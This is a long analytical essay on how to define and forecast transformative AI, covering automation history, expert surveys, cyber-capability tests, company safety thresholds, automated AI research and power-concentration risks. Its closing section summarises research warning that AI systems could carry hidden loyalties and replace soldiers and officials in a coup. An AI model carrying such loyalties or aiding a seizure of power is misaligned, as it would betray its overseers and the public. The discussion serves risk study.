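In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used a survey of what individual workers do. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of being automated, but only about a quarter of these clerks worked without group work or face-to-face contact. Accounting for such differences reduced the share of American jobs at high risk from 47% to 9%. In 2017, the consulting firm PwC used the same survey with a different statistical model and estimated 38%. These estimates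 are a poor basis for a threshold because they can vary this much without any change in technology.

The ranking of occupations by risk has proved somewhat more accurate than the headline figure. *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez, OECD, 2021) applied a later version of these risk scores to 21 countries. Between 2012 and 2019, employment in the high-risk occupations still grew, but by 6%, compared with 18% in the low-risk ones.

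Outcomes varied a lot between occupations. Frey and Osborne gave bank tellers a 98% probability of automation, and more than a third of American teller jobs disappeared between 2012 and 2023. They gave accountants and auditors 94%, yet employment rose from about 1.3 million to 1.6 million. The two decades their forecast covers won't end until 2033, and AI can now do much of what they thought would be hard to automate, so some of the occupations they rated safe may be less secure than those they rated at risk.

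### Simple tasks and expert tasks

Automation's effect on pay and employment in a job may depend more on which tasks a machine takes over than on how many. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, start from the idea that expertise raises pay partly by limiting who can do a job. If a machine takes over the simple tasks, workers spend more of their time on the difficult ones. Fewer people are qualified for the job, so employment falls and pay rises. If the machine takes over the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so employment rises and pay falls.

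Computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks lost mostly basic bookkeeping, which left them with more problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost some of their most skilled tasks, such as checking stock against specifications and calculating prices, but kept the counting and stocking.

| | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
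|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Pay is adjusted for inflation. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations, measuring expertise by the rarity of the words in task descriptions. They also found a separate effect from the number of tasks, since occupations that lost tasks tended to shrink. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because more productive clerks met all the demand for their work.

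This creates a problem for both kinds of threshold. Counting automatable tasks would have suggested similar futures for the two groups of clerks. A skill threshold set at expert level could even suggest that employment will fall when it will rise. If people are still needed for the remaining tasks, a machine that takes over a job's most expert tasks may open the job to more people while cutting its pay.

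Radiology hasn't followed this pattern so far, because radiologists still read the scans even when AI helps. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (2026), breast radiologist Wendie Berg suggests that if AI read scans alone, it could greatly affect pay where pay depends on the volume of work. However, less expert workers couldn't easily enter the field, because the law requires a medical licence.

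### What each threshold would have predicted

| Case | From the machine's skill | From the share of work it could do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | Replacement by 2026 | At most about a third fewer for the same number of scans | About 10% more in ten years |
| Telephone operators | Losses of unknown size | Up to 80% fewer in large cities | 50–80% fewer young operators in smaller cities that switched |
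| Bank tellers | Losses of unknown size | About a third fewer per branch | Little change until about 2010, then a steep fall |
| Accounting and inventory clerks | Similar losses for both | Similar losses for both | Opposite results |

Estimates of the share of work a machine could do were better than skill thresholds for predicting how many workers a particular office or exchange would need. AT&T's engineers made the 80% projection in the 1910s, and it was about right because they knew the equipment, its cost and the work it would replace. But these estimates couldn't predict how much demand would grow, which decided whether an occupation shrank nationally. Skill thresholds were useful mainly for identifying occupations to watch. Neither measure would have reliably predicted when these changes would happen.

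An economy-wide threshold of 50% would have correctly classified all of these machines as not transformative. But the telephone operators who lost their careers could not have used it to foresee that loss, since operators were only about 2% of working women.

Four or five cases can't settle much, especially when people tend to choose them for the lesson they teach. Bank tellers were a reassuring example in 2010 but are a worrying one now. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that their findings apply more widely because the shock was so large and sudden. That argument is reasonable for a machine that eliminates one common job, but much less convincing for AI that can do most kinds of work at once.

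Young women who could no longer become telephone operators found work because automatic exchanges couldn't do other jobs, such as typing letters or serving food. Fewer jobs would have been open to them if the same equipment had also done secretarial work. Similarly, an economist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez expects most jobs to be reasonably safe unless AI makes a leap to something like AGI.

Some of the obstacles in these cases, such as liability and the need to reorganise, don't depend on the machine being narrow, so they are good reasons to expect delays with more general AI too. The cases can't show how long those delays would last. They also can't test how well either threshold works as a warning of strategic danger, because telephone switches and cash machines posed none.

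## Expert surveys and forecasts

Earlier cases of automation can't show when AI will cross either kind of threshold, so any date has to come from forecasts. Those forecasts depend heavily on which threshold the question describes, and sometimes on small details of its wording.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports their answers to two questions about when machines will outperform people at everything.

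One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. Both questions included instructions to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

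The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 forecast for occupations, which put the date 122 years away.

| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance, 2023 survey | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance, 2023 survey | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance, 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |
| 50% chance, 2016 survey | 2061 | 2138 |

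In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for full automation is 69 years later than the one for high-level machine intelligence. These dates are hard to reconcile. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that beat people at every task can also do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence.

Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave later dates when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks, but they suggest several explanations. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may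 also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may have answered about adoption despite the instruction not to.

Sarma and colleagues, reviewing the survey for RAND, write that its estimate for full automation requires "economic deployment" as well as capability, but the question explicitly excluded deployment. Some respondents probably misread the definition too, since even professional analysts did. The 69 years are therefore a poor estimate of how long firms will take to adopt AI that can already do everything.

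The answer format also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents gave the year by which they expected a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of each milestone, and the other half gave the chance of reaching it within fixed periods, such as 10 or 20 years. People who named years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while people who named probabilities put it 34 years away. The published date combines both sets of answers.

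Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part in its survey, and expertise in AI doesn't make someone a good forecaster. The survey is also out of date, although Sarma and colleagues still treated it as the latest large expert survey in early 2026. Its respondents expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In November 2026, mathematicians proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, with the help of AI.

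Forecasts of transformative AI can depend heavily on the exact share of work used to define it. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 about when AI would be able to do given shares of the tasks people are paid to do. The median respondent gave AI an even chance of reaching 90% within 25 years and 99% within 50 years, so raising the threshold by nine percentage points doubled the forecast time.

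### Forecasters who keep the definitions apart

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. (The economic model by Imas, Koh and Legg uses the same name for a more specific set of assumptions.) "Full AGI" would cover the whole range of human thought, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. In an interview reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. By November 2026, he had raised his estimate for minimal AGI before 2028 to a provisional 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

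Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave forecasts for two much more demanding milestones that month. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, though Erdil said "10-20%" in the discussion itself. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

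These forecasts can all be right. AI might be able to do typical cognitive tasks in 2027, fail to set off an explosion by 2029, and take over all work in 2040. Legg compares AI with most people, while Erdil's 20% concerns the best experts and one particular way of surpassing them. Full automation sets the aggregate-substitution threshold at 100%. Putting all the dates on one "AGI" timeline would suggest a disagreement that might not exist.

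Differing targets also make it hard to tell how far a forecaster has changed his mind. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil expected AGI to take another three decades. His median of 2040 for full automation is about 15 years earlier, but part of that difference could come from forecasting full automation rather than AGI.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted both discussions, expects superintelligence by 2030. Yet in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic learning abilities that make workers productive. On this view, AI can be impressive by individual standards and still fall well short of a threshold based on how much work it can replace, but the gap could close within a few years.

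### What Americans' answers imply

For the scenarios in their economic model, Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults. They didn't ask people to choose a definition of transformative AI. Instead, they asked about five things:

- when AI will be able to do each of eight cognitive tasks of increasing difficulty
- how widely people will use AI
- how much it will raise productivity
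- whether it will automate work or augment workers
- how long a displaced worker will need to find a new job.

The eight tasks resemble skill thresholds, and the other questions cover what such thresholds leave out. Korinek and colleagues put the median answer to each question into their model. The result was close to their "substantial" scenario, in which GDP in 2030 is about 8% higher than without AI and employment in cognitive occupations is 4% lower. Most of the workers no longer in cognitive occupations would be working in other ones, since unemployment in that scenario is less than one percentage point higher.

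This doesn't mean that the typical American expects those results. Medians taken separately can describe a combination that few people believe in. Suppose three people estimate the share of tasks AI can affect and how often firms will use it for them:

| | Tasks AI affects | Use on those tasks | Share of work AI performs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Ben | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Carla | 40% | 40% | 16% |
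| Median | 40% | 40% | 5% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 16%, although two of the three people expect 5%. Views in the actual survey varied widely, so the same method could give a figure that is noticeably too high or too low.

People give a lower figure when asked directly about growth. In Karger, Kuusela and colleagues' *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a study involving the Forecasting Research Institute, the median member of the public expected GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with 5.4% in Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario. The comparison is rough because the studies used different samples and took place months apart. The gap may exist because people haven't worked out what their own views about AI imply for the economy, or because they expect obstacles that the model leaves out.

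### Disagreement about AI and about its effects

Karger and colleagues also surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers and superforecasters, who are people with a proven record of unusually accurate predictions. Everyone considered three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
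- In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people.
- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, including all freelance software engineers, paralegals and clerical workers.

In the scenarios, an ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people, whether or not anyone was using it. The scenarios therefore describe something close to the share of work AI could feasibly do, although many of their milestones compare AI with individual workers.

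The average economist gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 61.4%. Even so, the median forecast for GDP growth was 2.5% in every group, only slightly above standard projections. Under the rapid scenario, experts expected growth of around 4% and a fall in labour force participation from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

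Experts can disagree about the economy because they expect different AI or because they expect different effects from the same AI. Suppose two economists both forecast 2% growth without rapid AI progress. If they agree that rapid progress would bring 4% growth but put the chance of such progress at 20% and 40%, their overall forecasts are 2.4% and 2.8%. If they agree on a 30% chance but expect rapid progress to bring 3% and 10% growth, their forecasts are 2.3% and 4.4%. Karger and colleagues separated the two sources statistically and found that most disagreement about long-run outcomes came from different expectations about AI's effects. Differences between the groups surveyed were also small compared with those within each group, so the debate isn't simply one between economists and AI specialists.

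Forecasts of benchmark results fit this finding. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later predicted 2025 benchmark results about equally well. The two groups differed more on what would follow from those results. But Erdil's dispute with Daniel Kokotajlo, who puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, is largely about AI itself, since it depends on how strongly better AI would speed up further progress.

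The experts' forecasts for the rapid scenario look low compared with the task-based models. If growth were 4% instead of 2.5% for 20 years, the economy would end up about a third larger. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario reaches a similar gain by 2030, with AI performing only 30% of the work. Economists in the survey mentioned slow adoption, infrastructure bottlenecks and government policy, which could explain the difference, though a survey can't establish whether they or the models are right. They were also much less confident in their forecasts for the rapid scenario.

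### What experts expect before AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of experts and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that defined AGI using both kinds of threshold. A commercially available system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional from 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the AI can cost up to five times as much as equivalent human labour, so a system could meet the definition even if no employer had a reason to replace workers with it.

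The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40% (0.80 × 0.50).

The same panel rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that it will be comparable to agriculture and an 11% chance that it will be comparable to the rise of humans, or 35% in total. Their answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (0.80 × 0.25). Many of them therefore seem to think AI could transform the world without meeting a very demanding definition of AGI. Karnofsky also thought this when he chose a broader definition. The comparison isn't exact, because the 35% is based on averages and the 20% on medians.

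### How to settle a forecast

A forecasting question about individual skill needs a test that someone can run. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, asks when developers will announce the first "general AI system". A copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires one system to reliably pass a two-hour Turing test. Judges exchange text, images and audio with the system and with people, and ask difficult questions to try to tell them apart. The system must also meet other criteria, including some for robotics. In July 2026, Metaculus's median forecast was November 2030, while the median for a question about a "weakly general" system was September 2027.

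Such a test gives a fairly clear answer, but somebody has to organise it. If no company does, the question could stay open for years after AI is able to pass it. Legg's proposed test for AGI is even harder to finish, since teams with full access to the system would spend months searching for weaknesses.

Forecasting questions about the whole economy are usually settled using statistics. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* reproduces a Forecasting Research Institute question that will be settled by a future edition of a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study, or by a similar study. In 2025, experts forecast 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030. This measure is closer than most to the share of work that AI performs, but it counts an hour of work as "assisted" even if AI saves the worker only a minute.

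Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* uses employment figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Its forecasters expect US employment to rise by 1% by 2027, then to be down 0.5% by 2030 and 4% by 2035. Anyone will be able to check these numbers, but a recession could cause the predicted declines without AI, and people could keep their jobs while AI does much of the work. The forecasters also consider what customers want, which exposure scores don't measure. Teachers have high exposure scores, but the forecasters expect only a mild decline in teaching jobs because parents will want people in classrooms.

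The hardest forecasts to settle are about work that AI could do but doesn't. In a 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the median respondent thought that 21.5% of paid tasks could already be automated and that 40% could be in five years. The five years ended in 2023, and nobody can say whether the forecast was right. Korinek and colleagues estimate that, as of mid-2026, AI affects 14% of tasks, weighted by pay. That doesn't refute the earlier figure, because it leaves out tasks that AI could automate but doesn't yet affect.

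The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by letting its panel vote, but forecasters are then predicting the panel's opinions. It asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario as the best description of AI progress by 2030. The average expert expected 23% to choose "rapid", which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that these are different claims. Someone certain that exactly 23 of 100 panellists would choose "rapid" would think it had no chance of winning a majority. The institute has since corrected the wording, according to *Introducing LEAP*.

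Skill questions are easier to settle, so there is more evidence about how well people answer them. Most forecasts have been too cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert predicted that AI would score 33% on a difficult coding benchmark by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score on one set of the benchmark's problems soon after the survey closed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came a year later. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did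 better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

This record is a good reason to expect AI to reach skill thresholds sooner than the surveys suggest, but a much weaker reason to bring forward forecasts about jobs. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who predicted AI's abilities well have done worse at predicting politics, the economy and culture. The target dates of most long-range employment forecasts haven't arrived, so nobody knows whether those forecasts are also too cautious.

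Surveys are even less helpful for comparing the thresholds as warnings of strategic danger. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers about particular risks, and 73% of them said that AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. The question didn't cover how skilled AI would have to be to create that danger, or how much of the economy's work it would be doing by then.

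## Evidence on strategic risk

Some dangers require AI to do far more of the economy's work than others. An AI that is good at breaking into computer networks can do serious harm while doing almost none of the world's work. To speed up its own development, AI would have to do much of the work of one small industry. Governments could stop depending on their citizens' labour only if AI did a large part of everyone's work.

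### Breaking into networks

On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that two OpenAI models had compromised Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, without human help. Zero Energy had stronger security than AISI's earlier simulations and, unlike them, no weakness planted for models to find (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports results on a test that AISI spent five months building and securing. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

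Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with any true success rate above about 75%, but only on this one network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was defending the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in separate cyber tests, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the "Elite" category. The models can therefore break into a well-built but undefended network, but they are still some way from being able to break into any given company.

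This ability developed quickly. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier AISI simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that the simulation would take a person 20 hours. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete was doubling every 8 months, then shortened its estimate to 4.7 months the following February. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected AI to take much longer to beat Zero Energy. Even direct tests of skill may therefore give only a few months' warning.

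A threshold based on total work would have given no warning, because Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI was doing a little over 1% of American work in mid-2026.

Real attacks also increased that autumn, but they were quite different from the AISI test. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. Their attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, roughly eight times the rate in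 spring, though it isn't clear how many of the attacks involved AI.

A threshold requiring AI to beat the best human hackers would have missed this increase, because the attackers benefited mainly from cheap AI of moderate skill. The change resembles a rise in the share of work AI can feasibly do, because the AI does a criminal's job acceptably and for less money. But thresholds that count legal, paid jobs don't include that work.

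### Company safety thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (as revised in early 2026) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (as revised in 2025) each require stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain abilities. The table gives their main terms.

| | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Critical": AI can develop new attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention" | "High": "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | "Critical": a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
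| Anthropic | No comparable level | Significant help to people with "basic technical backgrounds" | AI can automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe harm | Enough help to groups with low to medium resources to add severe harm | AI can replace any Google AI research team at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs" |

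A model can also reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattacks if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI concluded that its results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

The cyber level resembles an individual-skill threshold, although it compares AI with the defences it has to overcome instead of with a person. The biological levels measure how much AI adds to what a person can already do. An AI could be worse than every expert and still provide dangerous help to someone with no training.

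Neither family of definitions counts how many people gain an ability, though spreading an ability can add more to risk than making existing experts more skilled. For example, if one in a million people would use a biological weapon if able to make one, and 1,000 experts have that ability, the expected number of dangerous people is 0.001. If AI gave the same ability to 10 million people with some scientific training, the expected number would be 10. Making the 1,000 experts twice as skilled would be far less dangerous.

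Most of the evidence about biological risk comes from tests and expert judgment, because nobody can safely run the decisive experiment. A model can also do well on written questions and still be little help with practical laboratory skills. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the biological threshold. Those protections may have been unnecessary, a possibility Anthropic accepted in advance.

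On 7 August 2026, while GPT-6 Astra was still in development, OpenAI required researchers to run it in more secure environments after preliminary evidence that it might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. An economic measure could not have prompted this, since the model had no customers.

However, the effect on the overall pace of research was small. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the computing power used for one type of training on Astra-class models fell by a further 59% in the following week. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models.

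Google DeepMind's level for automating AI research is defined by how much of one kind of team's total work AI can replace, and it includes a cost test. Companies' frameworks therefore don't consistently favour either type of definition. They use skill thresholds where one skill is enough to cause harm, and replacement thresholds where the danger comes from AI taking over an entire process.

### How much AI research AI already does

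OpenAI's researchers now hand a lot of work to AI agents. In a November instalment of the series, OpenAI estimated that in October agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that better models may not explain all of the improvement, because researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% when writing the code that runs finished models for users.

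The 46% is a success rate on delegated tasks, so it doesn't mean that AI does nearly half of OpenAI's research. If researchers delegated 40% of their work and agents completed 46% of that, AI would be doing about 18% of the total. OpenAI also found in September that people still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning made up very little of what agents produced. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention at least once.

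Anthropic has published a figure closer to the share of work that AI actually does. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The figure weights tasks by the time people would spend on them. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Claude provides some of the ratings behind the figure, which is a reason for caution.

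Sarma and colleagues suggest that if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research, policymakers should revise any plans that assume slow progress. Anthropic's figure had reached 26%, about half that threshold, after six months of very fast growth.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

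Those two figures imply that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). If AI did 26% of the work and people spent all their time on the rest, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Part of the gap could come from AI's help on tasks that people still lead, or from METR measuring improvement on tasks with clear answers, which may be easier to speed up than research in general.

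Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The result's plausible range runs from 1.1 to 2.9, so nobody can say with confidence whether a company is above or below a threshold of 2. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but not yet twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR used figures from the report's private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought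 the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Milestones on the way to superintelligence

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes how automated research might lead to AI far beyond human ability. It has four milestones:

- A superhuman coder does the coding work of AI research as well as the company's best engineer, but much faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies.
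- A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all the mental work in AI research, including choosing what to study.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better at this work than the best person.
- Artificial superintelligence is much better than the best person at every cognitive task.

A companion forecast assumed that the superhuman coder would speed up algorithmic progress about fivefold and the superhuman researcher about 25-fold. In the scenario, AI passes all four milestones during 2027. Late in 2025, the same group's AI Futures Model replaced the coder milestone with an "automated coder" able to take over all of a leading AI project's coding. The new milestone is defined less by comparison with the best engineer and more by how much of one team's work AI can take over.

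The milestones are specific enough to check. METR's figure of 1.9 is well short of the fivefold speed-up expected from a superhuman coder, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The scenario's later stages are forecasts, and there is no data yet on whether a superhuman coder would quickly lead to a superhuman researcher. A lack of good ideas, or of computing power for experiments, could hold back the researcher even after someone had built the coder.

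### When faster research feeds on itself

Whether automated research leads to an explosion depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Suppose that A is the amount of AI labour a fixed stock of chips can supply, and that A improves as total past research, I, accumulates:

A = I^r

Each doubling of total research then doubles A r times. If AI does all the research, new research arrives at a rate proportional to A. Doubling A requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the previous one. Twice as much AI labour is available to do it. The time needed for each doubling therefore changes by a factor of

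2^(1/r) / 2

If r is 1.5, this factor is 0.79, so after a first doubling that took 12 months, the next would take 9.5 months and the one after that 7.6. Progress speeds up like this only if r is greater than 1. If r is 0.7, the factor is 1.35, so the second doubling would take 16 months and progress would keep slowing down, even with AI doing all the research.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, extends this kind of reasoning to a network of research fields, in which progress in one field helps the others. Suppose r is 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chips. Neither field could sustain an explosion alone. But AI labour depends on both, so if AI did all the research in both fields, their returns would add up to 1.2, which is above the threshold of 1. Better chips have to be manufactured before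 they can help, however, so this loop would run more slowly than one that needed only software.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) describes its conditions for explosive growth as "demanding". Estimates of r from past software progress fall on both sides of one, and they come from periods when people did the research. A shortage of computing power, or any essential step that still needed a person, would be a bottleneck. The explosion is therefore a result from models in which r, the most important number, is uncertain, while the current acceleration is based on observation.

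This also limits what a skill threshold can predict. An AI that matched the best researcher would start an explosion if r were 1.5 but only boost research temporarily if r were 0.7, and testing the AI couldn't show which would happen.

### The case that broad automation matters more

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that it is a mistake to focus on automated research. Formal research has accounted for a fairly small part of past economic growth, so automating it would be worth much less than automating ordinary work. Research jobs also require more than reasoning. A medical scientist has to run experiments, manage people and adapt to surprises over many months, and an AI able to do all that could probably do most other jobs as well.

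On this view, AI will spread through the economy before it can take over research. The largest changes will come from billions of AI workers doing everyday tasks, and people will see these changes coming. A threshold based on the total amount of work AI can replace would then also give reasonable warning of most strategic dangers, because no small group could secretly use automation to get far ahead of everyone else.

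Their argument about value is persuasive, especially for medicine and other fields that depend on laboratories. Their argument about order looks weaker for AI research, which people do almost entirely on computers. By August 2026, Claude led 26% of this work at Anthropic, while AI performed only about 1% of work across the American economy. The two measures aren't identical, but that probably doesn't account for such a large gap. AI companies also have unusually good reasons to automate their own work first, since they know the technology and get access to new models before anyone else.

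Erdil and Barnett could still be right that most of AI's effects on the world will come from its spread through the economy. That will happen if automated research slows down because it lacks computing power or practical experience.

### When institutions no longer need people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their future without any AI breaking the rules or seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because of votes, laws and consumer choice, and partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and serve in armies. If AI filled these roles better and more cheaply, institutions that relied on people would struggle to compete with those that didn't, and institutions would have less reason to care what people wanted.

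People who lose influence in one area could then find it harder to keep it in others, even if each step were legal and popular. Suppose a government gets most of its revenue from taxing a few AI companies. Those companies would gain influence over its laws, while voters who no longer earn wages would find it harder to fund campaigns or threaten a strike. AI-written news and entertainment could also shift public opinion in the companies' favour.

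States that rely on oil revenue are the closest historical comparison, because they depend less on taxing their citizens and many are undemocratic. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them, so income that doesn't come from citizens' work needn't destroy their influence.

Another objection is that pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies treat them rather well because they vote and own property. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and that no state has yet been able to function without workers. AI that faithfully served each individual might also help people notice the problem and organise against it, but competition could still push companies and governments towards choices that no individual wanted.

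The economic part of the argument has some support from models. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45% by 2030, and in several models of full automation it eventually approaches zero. The political part, that people would then lose control of their institutions, rests only on arguments and loose historical comparisons.

### Concentrated power

A small group might be able to use AI to seize power long before AI does most of the economy's work. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse. AI systems loyal to one leader could replace them. The paper also warns that developers could build hidden loyalties into AI systems, and that a group could keep the best AI to itself for planning, weapons design or cyberattacks.

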